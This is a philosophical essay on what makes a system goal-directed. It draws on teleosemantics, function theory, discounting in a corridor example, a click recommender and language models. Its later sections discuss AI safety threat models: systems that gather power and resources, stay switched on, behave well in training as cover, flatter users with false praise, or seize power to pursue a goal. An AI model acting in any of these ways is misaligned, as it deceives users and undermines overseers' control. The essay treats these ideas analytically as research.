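Philosophers have a further worry about defining dispositions by what would happen in a test. A glass in thick packing is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it, because the packing masks its fragility. A finkish disposition disappears in the conditions that should reveal it, as the glass's fragility would if a device hardened the glass whenever it was about to hit the floor. If goals are dispositions, something could mask or remove them in the same ways.

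Masks often keep a disposition from showing, but they are usually harmless to the theory. Smith's version requires only that people be disposed to act, other things being equal, so they keep their desires while asleep or drugged. If a parental filter blocks the videos a recommender chooses, the recommender is still disposed to seek clicks, and we can confirm this by turning the filter off. A mask can also make a goal look more short-sighted than it is. If the service ends every session after one video, we won't see that a recommender plans for long sessions.

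Finks are harder to deal with. Suppose the planner in the corridor has a safety device that freezes its choice in every cell as soon as any reward or the effect of any move changes. Until then, the planner calculates every move from the reward of 10. But if someone removed the 10, it would keep going right, just like the system with stored values. The simple test therefore classifies the planner as not adapting, although without the device it would have recalculated and turned left.

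To fix this problem for dispositions in general, the philosopher David Lewis proposed asking what the object would do if it kept the properties that underlie the disposition for long enough. The planner would turn left if the safety device did not remove its calculation, so by this test it has the disposition. The answer also depends on which system we mean. The planner alone adapts, but the system made up of the planner and the safety device does not. Similarly, the thermostat adapts only if we count its designers as part of the system.

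Both replies seem reasonable, but they make the account less purely behavioural. The planner with the safety device behaves exactly like a system with stored values that never update, whether an experimenter changes the rewards or the effects of the moves. To say that only one of them was disposed to turn left, we have to know how they work internally.

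## Goals as functions acquired through selection or training

A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to explain a historical idea of function, on which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped them to spread. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to minds, which offers a new way to distinguish systems that behave alike. Two of the corridor systems described earlier go right everywhere and may store the same six numbers. If they do, an engineer could not tell by inspecting them which one was after the 10, but could tell from a record of how each system got its numbers.

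### The result that a desire exists to produce

Much of the writing on teleosemantics concerns beliefs and perceptions. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau introduces the theory through truth conditions, the possible states of the world that would make a belief, sentence or map true. A goal instead has a satisfaction condition, the state of the world that would fulfil it. In earlier work, Papineau started with satisfaction conditions. On that theory, a desire is for a certain effect if a past selection process favoured desires of that type because they produced that effect. Beliefs then get their content from the desires they work with. If someone goes to the fridge because they want food, the belief involved is that there is food in the fridge, because that has to be true for the trip to satisfy the desire.

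Ruth Millikan published a similar theory in the same year, 1984, but hers focuses on whatever uses a signal. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped past beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. By the same reasoning, the dive's function is to get the beaver to safety.

Both theories need to distinguish the effects for which selection favoured a trait from its side effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only the pumping is its function.

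A desire that nobody has had before is a problem for Papineau, because selection can't have favoured it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance round a magnolia tree with two carrots for horns. Papineau can answer that the concepts in the desire got their content from older desires and beliefs, but critics ask why only some desires should get their content from their parts. The problem matters less for a system with one fixed aim, like most of the short-sighted systems in the earlier examples.

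Fred Dretske held that the relevant history is what the individual has learned in its own life. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains Dretske's theory with a bird that tries some red pellets, likes them and learns to eat them. The bird's visual system already had a state that occurred when red pellets were in view. Learning connected this state to pecking because of what the state indicated, so the bird now acts on a thought about red pellets. A thermostat doesn't act on a thought in this sense, because its makers wired it up. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, doesn't either, because it did not learn to do this. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count if evolution and design do not.

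Nicholas Shea ties a system's tasks to outcomes that meet two conditions. The system must produce the outcome robustly, from various starting points and in various surroundings, and some process must have stabilised the system's behaviour because it led to that outcome. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists the processes Shea accepts: natural selection, learning from feedback, and a behaviour's contribution to keeping the individual going. The robustness condition is close to what the dispositional account requires, so on Shea's view a system must both adapt and have the right history.

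These criteria are all historical, so behaviour is only evidence of whether a system meets them. Two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still have different functions. Recent history may matter more than ancient history. The emu's ancestors evolved wings for flight, but flight is no longer the function of an emu's small wings because selection stopped favouring them for it.

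### Short look-ahead, distant function

On a historical account, a system's look-ahead need not match the reach of its function. Its look-ahead is how far into the future it searches before acting, and the reach of its function is how far into the future we have to follow its effects to explain why the mechanism exists.

A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient does not look ahead. But its ancestors found more food by steering this way, so they grew and divided more. Those benefits came well after the turns that led to them. The steering mechanism's function therefore extends much further into the future than anything the bacterium detects.

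This also bears on whether the bacterium's goal is the chemical itself or the food that the chemical usually indicates. Suppose an experimenter releases a chemical that attracts the bacterium but has no food value, and the bacterium swims to where the chemical is strongest. The bacterium has succeeded if its goal is whatever it is disposed to reach, but it has failed if its goal is the result that explains why the mechanism exists, because it has found nothing to eat.

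### What the frog snaps for

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly. As Bergman describes the case, the frog's inner state might indicate a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. It would not seem to indicate a BB gun pellet, though a pellet might well trigger it. The possible functions of the snap are fulfilled at different times. The frog catches the object in an instant, gets nourishment from it over some hours, and may not have offspring until the next spring.

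Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which of two things a behaviour is aimed at if the two always occur together. If flies and small dark moving things coincided wherever frogs evolved, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait only for the properties that made a difference. The heart, for example, was selected for pumping blood, and its thumping is a side effect.

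That reply rules out side effects, but it still leaves every effect in a causal chain as a candidate. Karen Neander's example is a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The change increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it move to higher ground. There it finds richer summer pasture, becomes healthier and has more offspring. All of these effects helped the gene spread. Similarly, catching specks fed the frog, and being fed helped it breed, so none of the three candidates is a mere side effect.

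Neander thinks that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because selection could favour the visual system only for responses it could make, and nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eyes. But this is a theory of what the frog sees, whereas a goal depends on the effects of a behaviour. We can accept that the frog sees a speck and still hold that it snaps in order to eat.

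Millikan says the frog is after food, because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when the speck was edible. Critics reply that snapping also helped only when the fly carried no deadly infection and no crow was standing by, so by the same reasoning the frog may be after uninfected food in the absence of crows. Nicholas Agar combines two of the proposed goals into "small, dark, moving food". Carolyn Price proposes principles for finding the one correct function of each trait, though others have found problems with them.

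Dretske's answer depends on learning, and he developed it for ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. It isn't clear whether this is a case of misrepresentation, because the function of their magnets could be to indicate the magnetic field or to indicate the sediment. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. A bird that finds pellets by their colour, and later by the sound of the hopper, would pass this test. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a finite list of signals and might represent only the signals on that list.

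Producing offspring seems the least useful answer to what the frog's snapping is for. Every evolved trait that selection favoured contributed to reproduction, so this answer gives snapping the same function as croaking. It also misclassifies failures. Snapping fails when the frog swallows a pellet, but not when it swallows a fly and dies in a drought the following week. Food is therefore the best of the three candidates. But to choose it, we had to decide which failures count against snapping, and we cannot decide that from the history of selection alone. This makes the reach of a function less definite than a discount factor.

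Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the near and distant answers conflict. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid the snorf. Pietroski thinks that these kimu want to see red, and that we could check this by planting a red flag among the snorf, because the kimu would eagerly walk up to it.

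Millikan, however, accepts that on her theory the kimu's brain state represents the absence of snorf. Price defends this result by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than watching the sun rise. The intentional stance supports Pietroski's view, because we can predict the walk to the flag by ascribing a desire to see red, but not by ascribing a desire to avoid snorf. We can keep what is right in both views by saying that the kimu want to see red and that the function of this desire is to keep them away from snorf. Sexual desire is a more familiar example of a near aim with a distant function, since people can want sex without wanting children.

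### Training as selection

Butlin compares training with natural selection. In both, feedback from an environment determines which features persist. Natural selection changes how common traits are in a population, while training changes the weights of a single system. A feature that persists because it has a certain effect has the function of producing that effect.

Having a function is not enough for having a goal, since a heart has a function but pursues nothing. Butlin makes the same point about AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, an internal pattern came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training linked it to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for agency, but Butlin doesn't think it is an agent. He adds a requirement that the learning process be sensitive to instrumental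 value, meaning that the system learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to reward over a whole episode, for instance by leading to situations where more reward is available.

Q-learning meets this requirement. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the move, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose a learner in the corridor starts with every estimate at 0, uses γ = 0.9, corrects each estimate in full and always happens to go right. Its first run raises the estimate for going right from cell 3 to 10, its second raises the one for cell 2 to 9, and its third raises the one for cell 1 to 8.1. Credit for the reward of 10 has now reached the first move, although the learner never looks ahead when it chooses. At γ = 0 the middle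 term disappears, so the new situation doesn't affect the estimate and no credit passes back.

A system trained at γ = 0 therefore seems to have functions but no goals in Butlin's sense. He draws this conclusion about systems for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards and its choices never change the situation it faces. The click recommender is close to being such a system.

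The table applies both ideas to five systems in the corridor. All five follow the same three-line rule, which is to go right in every cell, and none of them looks ahead.

| How the rule arose | Function of going right from cell 1 | Does the system have a goal, on Butlin's view? |
|---|---|---|
| Every move to the right earned a higher immediate reward | To earn that reward | No |
| Q-learning at γ = 0.9, with 10 in cell 4 | To reach the 10 | Yes |
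| Someone tried many rules and kept the one with the best total reward | To reach the 10 | Probably |
| Supervised learning copied the moves of a planner | To match the planner's move | No |
| A random number generator produced it | None | No |

The third answer is "probably" because Butlin accepts a similar method called Monte Carlo control. It averages the total reward that followed each move and doesn't need to record which situations the moves led to.

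Butlin does not count a planner that searches a map supplied by its programmer as an agent, even if it searches to the end of the corridor, because it has learned nothing. His requirement therefore concerns how far the learning reached, and look-ahead is neither necessary nor sufficient. He still counts a system as an agent after its engineers have frozen it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning, but Kenton and colleagues generally count only the training process as the agent in such a case.

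The requirement seems too strict for simple cases. Imagine a bird that could learn only from immediate results, such as the pleasure of eating a pellet, but could still reach the pellets from wherever it stood by responding to one cue at a time. Its inability to learn a longer sequence does not seem a good reason to deny that its pecking has a goal. Butlin's reason for the requirement is that goals set standards for whole systems that interact with an environment over an episode, while functions can belong to parts. But someone who accepts Shea's conditions could reply that feedback stabilised the pecking because it got pellets, that the bird gets them robustly, and that this is enough for a goal.

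*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) avoids the problem by treating goal-directedness and planning as two of five separate dimensions of agency. Following Dennett, it counts a system as minimally goal-directed if attributing a goal to it is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling what it does, regardless of where the goal came from. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's account, and systems that can plan further ahead score higher. The click recommender could therefore have the goal of getting clicks and score zero for planning.

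### From the next click to the loyal customer

When training has reinforced each action only by its immediate reward, the function of the action is to produce that reward or whatever the reward tracked. The click recommender's reward was a number in a log that rose because users clicked, and users mostly clicked because something interested them. These results form a chain, as in the frog's case, so to identify the function we have to ask which of them made a difference to training.

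Training strengthened the recommender's choice just as much when a user clicked by mistake or because of a misleading title as when the user was interested, so interest made no difference of its own. Food value did make a difference to frogs, because a fly without any would not have helped them. So the function of the recommender's choices seems to be to get clicks, not to interest people, and it doesn't include anything that happens after the click.

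The function may extend beyond the next click if someone later selects among whole systems. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the recommender on clicks, runs each for three months and keeps the one whose users return most often. Any feature of that version that brought users back now persists partly because it did so, and has therefore acquired the function of bringing them back. The recommender still considers only the next click when it picks a video.

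This extension has limits, because selection can favour a feature only if the versions differ in it. If all 20 versions recommend lurid videos equally often, choosing between them gives that tendency no new function, and the videos may even be driving users away. If a version was chosen because its pages loaded faster, its way of choosing videos gains no new function either. The population-based training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues is a clearer case of a function acquired through selection. It copied learners that had done well over an interval, so a habit of cooperating could spread because of the rewards it produced several steps later, although each learner used γ = 0.

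Historical accounts also have difficulty with new features. *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives the example of a trait that helps bacteria survive as soon as it appears but, on the usual historical account, has no function until selection has favoured it over generations. Likewise, the winning recommender was already bringing users back during its three-month trial, but this did not yet explain why it existed. If its designers had built it to bring users back, it would have had that function from the start, as an alarm clock does, but only because of their intentions.

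### Functions in language models

Williams applies Shea's approach to language models. Training a model to predict the next token stabilises a tendency to produce probable text, so a model with only this training has the function of predicting probable tokens. True statements are often probable, but this training would not have corrected the model for producing a probable falsehood.

Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone knew yet. A model that completed "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would perform its function correctly, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

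Further training can change a model's function. Many developers ask people to compare a model's answers, train a second network to imitate their preferences, and use its scores as rewards. If people prefer answers that are true and helpful, truth helps to explain why the model's tendencies persist. Williams concludes that such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers. By the same reasoning, its functions can extend to later outcomes. A score for a complete answer can stabilise an early sentence because of how the answer ends, and a reward for finishing a long task can stabilise a step taken hours earlier.

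Williams describes predicting the next token as the model's "function or goal", while Butlin denies that a model trained only on this task has goals. During training, the model's output never affects its later inputs, so it cannot learn to produce one token for the sake of later ones. During use, each token it produces becomes part of its input, but it is no longer learning. Butlin also considers beam search, in which a translation program compares several possible sentences before producing one. He thinks this is not enough for agency, because the program's output is the whole sentence and is not chosen for its effect on later inputs.

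Dung would say that such a model has the goal of predicting text accurately, because he thinks attributing this goal best predicts the model's behaviour. But as the kettle letter showed, the attribution is little help in working out what a model will write, so its predictive value is a weak reason for ascribing the goal. Williams's historical reason for the same attribution is stronger, because next-token errors did drive the training.

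*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that teleosemantics requires the right kind of downstream use as well as a history of selection or training. If nothing later in a model uses an activation pattern that correlates with the end of a story, the pattern is not a representation of the ending, let alone a plan for it.

### Swampman

In a thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence creates an exact molecular duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The duplicate, called Swampman, does whatever Davidson would have done. If he goes to a fridge, we can predict that he will take out some food, so by Dennett's test he wants to eat. But neither evolution nor learning shaped him, so on a purely historical account none of his states has a function and he wants nothing.

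Many philosophers find this incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who also wanted to explain the mind in natural terms. Swampman was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls people "Swampman intuitionists" if they think any theory that denies him contentful states must be wrong. Butlin accepts only that Swampman would not *immediately* be an agent, since he begins to acquire a history once he starts learning from what happens to him.

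The same could happen to software if a disk fault produced exactly the click recommender's weights by chance. The resulting system would recommend the same videos but would not have the function of getting clicks. An ordinary copy would have that function, because its weights come from the original's, which exist because they got clicks.

Millikan accepts that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, but denies that this refutes her theory, which is about what desires are, not how people use the word. People could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of, but a liquid that only looked and tasted like water would not be water. She argues that humans resemble one another for a historical reason, which is why what we learn about some of them is a good guide to the rest. Swampman resembles them by accident, so he does not belong to the same kind.

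This reply is convincing only if we are interested in a historical kind. Someone who knows that Swampman is an exact duplicate can predict him as well as anyone could have predicted Davidson, however the resemblance came about. The historical account explains failure better. If Swampman's pineal gland never secreted melatonin, a supporter of Dennett could say that this was unusual for a body like his, but only a history would make it a malfunction in the teleosemantic sense.

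### Norms from self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for standards of success in how a system is organised now. A living thing has to keep maintaining itself to exist, and each of its parts relies on the others. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins need it to, and the heart needs them in turn. Swampman's organs would depend on one another from the start, so his heart would already have a function.

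Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, but they compare a single habit to a parasite and argue that standards for behaviour arise only when many habits depend on one another. An action is then goal-directed if it starts in relation to a goal, compensates for disturbances or switches strategy along the way, and ends in a way that makes sense, for instance when the system registers success or gives up.

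On this kind of account, a system can have goals even if it is short-sighted. A bacterium never looks ahead, but its swimming helps maintain it because the sugar it reaches supplies energy for its next swim. The account may also favour the view that the frog snaps to get food rather than to produce offspring, since only food helps maintain the frog.

A reward that someone else sets is different. The reward of 10 in cell 4 does not power or repair the corridor system, which would go on existing without ever reaching that cell. Such a reward therefore seems to give the system no goal of its own at any horizon, whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

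One objection is that a company may switch off any recommender that gets too few clicks, so clicks help keep a recommender running. Shea's condition about persistence might then apply. A supporter of the organisational account can answer that the company maintains the recommender, which produces and repairs none of its own parts.

Nightly retraining makes the answer less clear. A recommender that shows more cat videos collects more clicks on cat videos, and the next round of training makes it show still more of them. This tendency helps maintain itself, as a habit does. But it is a single loop that depends on servers and engineers for everything else, so it is closer to Barandiaran and Rama's parasite than to a system with goals of its own.

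## Whether looking far ahead is part of having a goal

Butlin is unusual among philosophers in requiring that a system learn from more than immediate results before it can have a goal. Dennett's intentional stance works equally well whether a system's desires concern the near or distant future. Psychologists call a rat goal-directed if it presses a lever for food less once it no longer wants the food, however soon the food would have arrived.

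Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness in 2021 and found that almost every AI alignment source they considered connected goal-directedness with how far ahead a system weighs the effects of its actions. Dennett and cognitive neuroscience, by contrast, allow for far-sightedness but don't treat it as especially important, so on their accounts a system that considered only short-term consequences could still be goal-directed.

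The reviewers turned the alignment view into a test for definitions of goal-directedness. Under this test, the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be. They presented this as an intuition they had collected but did not necessarily share, and warned that it may not apply outside AI alignment.

### Scale, act-based agents and bounded services

The AI researcher Richard Ngo states the requirement most directly. He describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six abilities: awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, scale, coherence and flexibility. A system has scale if its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future. Ngo treats all six as matters of degree and doesn't claim the list is complete. The corridor system that recalculates at γ = 0 would do very badly on scale but fairly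 well on flexibility and on choosing by outcomes, since it turns round when entering cell 0 starts to carry a penalty of 1.

Shah's list of AI designs that are not goal-directed includes act-based agents, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An act-based agent serves the short-term preferences that its user would have after plenty of time to think. The equivalent in chess would be the next move that a player would choose after a very long search. An act-based agent's short-term aim can therefore reflect a lot of foresight, as the overseer's approval did in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

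Serving someone's short-term preferences seems to count as having a goal. In the discussion below *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a reader asks why "do what this other agent likes" should not count as one. Shah replies that he would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed", though he still sees an important difference between having one's own goals and taking on someone else's. An agent that takes on a user's goals switches projects when the user does.

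In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. A machine translation service, for example, may draw on wide knowledge of history or chemistry but only turns one piece of text into another. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he says that AI systems do roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts such services with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

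A bounded service can still have a goal. Drexler writes of "systems with bounded goals" and accepts that we can model individual service providers as agents. Shah notes that a service which works in short episodes could still be goal-directed, even though it does not optimise over the long term. Both are mainly concerned with open-ended, long-term goals, and neither clearly makes foresight a condition of having any goal.

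### The argument for requiring foresight

The 2021 review suggests that the requirement to look far ahead comes from worries about safety. One worry is that systems with very different goals will share instrumental subgoals, such as getting money, getting computing power and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Another worry is that a system might behave well during training so that it can pursue other aims later.

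1. We want the concept of goal-directedness in order to explain behaviour such as gathering resources and deceiving people.
2. This behaviour pays only over long horizons.
3. A concept should include whatever its explanatory work needs.

Therefore, looking far ahead is part of being goal-directed.

Premise 1 is true of many alignment researchers. Shah, commenting on a draft of the review, said he wants a definition of goal-directedness to help him understand AI risk, and he doubted that an account of what people ordinarily mean by goals would help much. But psychologists use the concept to explain why one rat stops pressing a lever and another carries on, and we have used it to predict which video a recommender will show. Neither use involves hoarding or deceit. The argument can therefore support a foresight requirement only for a concept meant for understanding AI risk.

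Premise 2 is too broad, because some deception benefits the deceiver immediately. A chatbot that seeks approval for each reply can get it by telling a user that a bad poem is good. Only deception with a delayed benefit, such as behaving well in training as a cover, needs a longer horizon. This is one reason Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion between AI systems include using fixed copies without memory, so that each answer is a single decision made without knowledge of earlier ones.

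Resources can also accumulate without anyone looking far ahead. Ngo points out that humans took over the world without planning over centuries. Many individuals extended their influence a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, and evolution had given them short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself. An AI system could similarly pursue power for its own sake, or its owners could hand power to it. Premise 2 is more plausible if we limit it to gathering resources as a means to something else, because the system's horizon then has to be long enough to include the benefit.

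### A side cell in the corridor

We can work out how long that is by adding a side cell to the corridor, next to cell 1. Entering the side cell gives no reward, but it raises the reward in cell 4 from 10 to 20. The detour takes two extra moves, one in and one out. A system that goes straight from cell 1 to cell 4 gets the 10 on its third move, for a discounted value of 10γ². If it takes the detour, it gets the 20 on its fifth move, for a discounted value of 20γ⁴.

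| Discount factor | Left for the 1 | Straight to the 10 | Side cell, then the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| γ = 0.9 | 1 | 8.1 | 13.1 |

The detour is better than going straight when γ is above about 0.71, because 20γ⁴ then exceeds 10γ². The system heads for cell 4 when γ is above about 0.32. Between these values, it gives up the reward next door and walks three steps for a larger one, but skips the cell that would double that larger reward. A system can therefore pursue a goal several steps away without first collecting things that would help.

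Moving the goal further away doesn't change this. If a means multiplies a reward by k and costs d extra moves, it is worth collecting when

kγᵈ > 1

The distance to the reward cancels out, so if cell 4 were 100 moves away and no nearer cell gave a reward, a system with γ = 0.5 would still move toward cell 4 and ignore the side cell.

A system may collect means to a near goal even when it is too short-sighted to pursue a more distant one. Suppose the side cell instead raises the reward in cell 0 from 1 to 20. At γ = 0.3, walking to the far reward of 10 is worth only 0.9, so without the side cell the system would take the 1. But visiting the side cell and then going left is worth 20 × 0.3² = 1.8, so the system makes the detour. A detour that gives no reward on its first move can have value at any γ above 0, but it has none at γ = 0.

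A horizon that sounds short can also give a fast system plenty of time to act. Shah imagines an AI system that gets instructions from a person each day and plans no further than the end of that day. He thinks very powerful optimisation over even one day would probably be unsafe.

### Power and the discount factor

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, explains more generally why systems might gather the means to achieve goals. It measures the power of a situation roughly by how well a system could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most rewards lead to situations that keep more options open. Because the measure uses discounted rewards, a situation's power depends on γ.

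A small example shows the effect. A system must choose between a closed room, where it will stay for good, and a hall. From the hall it must go on to one of three other rooms and stay there. Each place has a reward for every step spent in it, drawn at random from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At γ = 0, the system compares the closed room only with the hall itself, so it picks the hall half of the time. As γ approaches 1, almost all that matters is where it ends up. The best of the four rooms is beyond the hall three times out of four, so it picks the hall about three-quarters of the time. In general, the probability of picking the hall is

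1/2 + γ/4

The attraction of having more options therefore grows with γ and disappears at γ = 0. But even for very far-sighted systems, about a quarter of the possible rewards favour the closed room, so a system with one of those rewards gives up its options despite looking far ahead.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) aims to extend these results to systems that learn their goals. It assumes, for simplicity, that training picks at random from all the goals consistent with the training rewards. It argues that the results on power can help predict undesirable behaviour in new situations.

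In our example, the strength of such a prediction depends on the horizon of the learned goal. Suppose a system's training never involved the hall or the rooms, so that every combination of rewards for them is consistent with its training. If the system learned one of these combinations at random, it would enter the hall 72.5% of the time at γ = 0.9, but only 50% at γ = 0. Someone who knew only that the system had learned some goal could not tell which figure to use.

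### Dangerous goals and goals in general

Even if seeking power usually requires a long horizon, this may show only which goals are dangerous, not which systems have goals. Shah makes a similar point in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He expects a system that optimises for some goal over the long term to want more power and resources, but he regards this as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour and "not its defining characteristic". Being goal-directed means pursuing a particular goal, and power is useful for many different goals.

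This reply challenges premise 3. To explain why a house burned down, we may need to mention both dry timber and a strong wind, but that doesn't make wind part of the definition of dry timber. Likewise, to explain why a system gathers resources, we need to mention its goal, its horizon, its knowledge that the resources would help and its opportunity to get them. If everything in that explanation were part of the concept of having a goal, a system would lose its goal whenever it lost the opportunity to get resources.

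Adding foresight to the concept would not be enough to predict the dangerous behaviour anyway. Ngo observes that a highly agentic AI system might never seek influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own intelligence would only keep you waiting. (The exact goal matters, however. If the agent wanted to deliver the milk within as few ticks of your watch as possible, it might start by breaking the watch.)

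*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* describes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, though a far-sighted agent normally would. In the corridor with the side cell, such an agent would prefer a five-move run that earns 20 to one that earns 10, but would have no preference between the five-move run that earns 20 and a three-move run that earns 10. According to the paper, we cannot represent such an agent as maximising expected utility, because its preferences are incomplete. But it can still care about results several moves away, so it seems to have distant goals without a preference for keeping its run going.

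A defender of the requirement can answer that a technical term may mean whatever its users need it to mean. Ngo introduces his list to identify systems that might seek influence, and scale clearly belongs on such a list. Shah has suggested that "goal-directed" may be the wrong term for the property that interests him, and that something like "thing that pursues the standard convergent instrumental subgoals" might be better. If everyone used the longer phrase, much of the disagreement would disappear.

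Whether we call a 

short-sighted system goal-directed matters because people draw conclusions from the term. If the click recommender's owners ban lurid titles, a recommender that scores each new set of videos by likely clicks will show the next most tempting ones. Someone who hears that it isn't goal-directed may expect the ban to end the trouble. To predict what it will do, we need to know that it pursues clicks, but not whether it considers what happens afterwards.

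### How far a goal reaches

We can ask how far a system's goals reach instead of setting a minimum horizon for having a goal. The biologist Michael Levin describes this reach as the system's "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goals it can pursue. On this view, a bacterium has goals, but they are very small and concern the concentration of chemicals around it over the next few moments. A dog's goals extend further, but presumably not to what will happen in another town next month. People can work for results they won't live to see.

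A system can pursue larger or more distant goals than any of its parts. Levin's examples include the cells of a salamander, which individually regulate little beyond their own condition but together regrow a lost leg and stop when it is complete. Shah describes a possible AI system that is similar. One service spends an hour producing a long-term plan, and another spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the step after that. Neither service optimises beyond its hour, but together they could work towards a goal years away.

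To measure reach, we could find the longest delay at which changing a reward would change what the system does now. This gives a definite limit for the two-move searcher described earlier, which ignores the reward in cell 4 when it starts from cell 1, however large that reward is. A system that discounts has no such limit unless γ = 0. To outweigh a reward of 1 now, a reward ten steps later has to exceed 1/γ¹⁰, which is about 2.9 at γ = 0.9, 1,024 at γ = 0.5 and ten billion at γ = 0.1. For most systems, then, we can say how far a goal reaches only if we also say how large the rewards are.

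It is not yet settled whether a goal's reach and a system's degree of goal-directedness are one scale or two. Under the test in the 2021 review, one should increase with the other. The corridor example suggests that a system can have more of one and less of the other. The system with γ = 0 always goes left from cell 1 and gets the top maximum entropy goal-directedness score of 0.69 for the immediate reward. A clumsy planner with γ = 0.9 that goes right from cell 1 only 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the long-run return. The planner's goal reaches further, but assuming that goal improves our predictions much less.

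Looking far ahead and having a goal seem to go together partly because a system with a distant goal has more chances to meet obstacles and correct its course, which gives an observer more evidence of the goal from a single run. Some measures also have the link built in. Xu and Rivera's, for example, compared policies with those of far-sighted reward-seekers. These considerations affect how easily we detect a goal, but they don't show that a system with a nearer goal pursues it any less.

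The discussion of Ngo's list includes a harder case for separating the scales. Imagine two systems whose goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. One thinks about the proof. The other first seizes power and turns the galaxy into a computer. It seems natural to say that they have the same goal and that the power-seeker has more agency. But the power-seeker need not have more foresight, because the thinker might be prepared to work on the proof for a thousand years. The thinker differs in considering only one kind of means. Looking far ahead and considering a wide range of means are therefore also separate abilities, though a system may need both to be dangerous in the way that alignment researchers fear.

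Some recent work treats looking ahead separately from having a goal. Dung scores planning apart from goal-directedness, and the 2026 evaluation of language model agents included tasks with instrumental goals in addition to its other tests. Under both approaches, we can ask what a system is trying to do now even if it doesn't look far ahead.

Keeping the scales separate also helps us describe how goals change. Ngo expects that AI systems may extend goals learned in small training environments to much larger settings, much as some people try to influence events centuries ahead, although evolution never selected them for that. A system trained to accumulate resources in short episodes might go on to accumulate them over years. On a single scale, we would have to call it more goal-directed than before, even if it pursued resources no more reliably.
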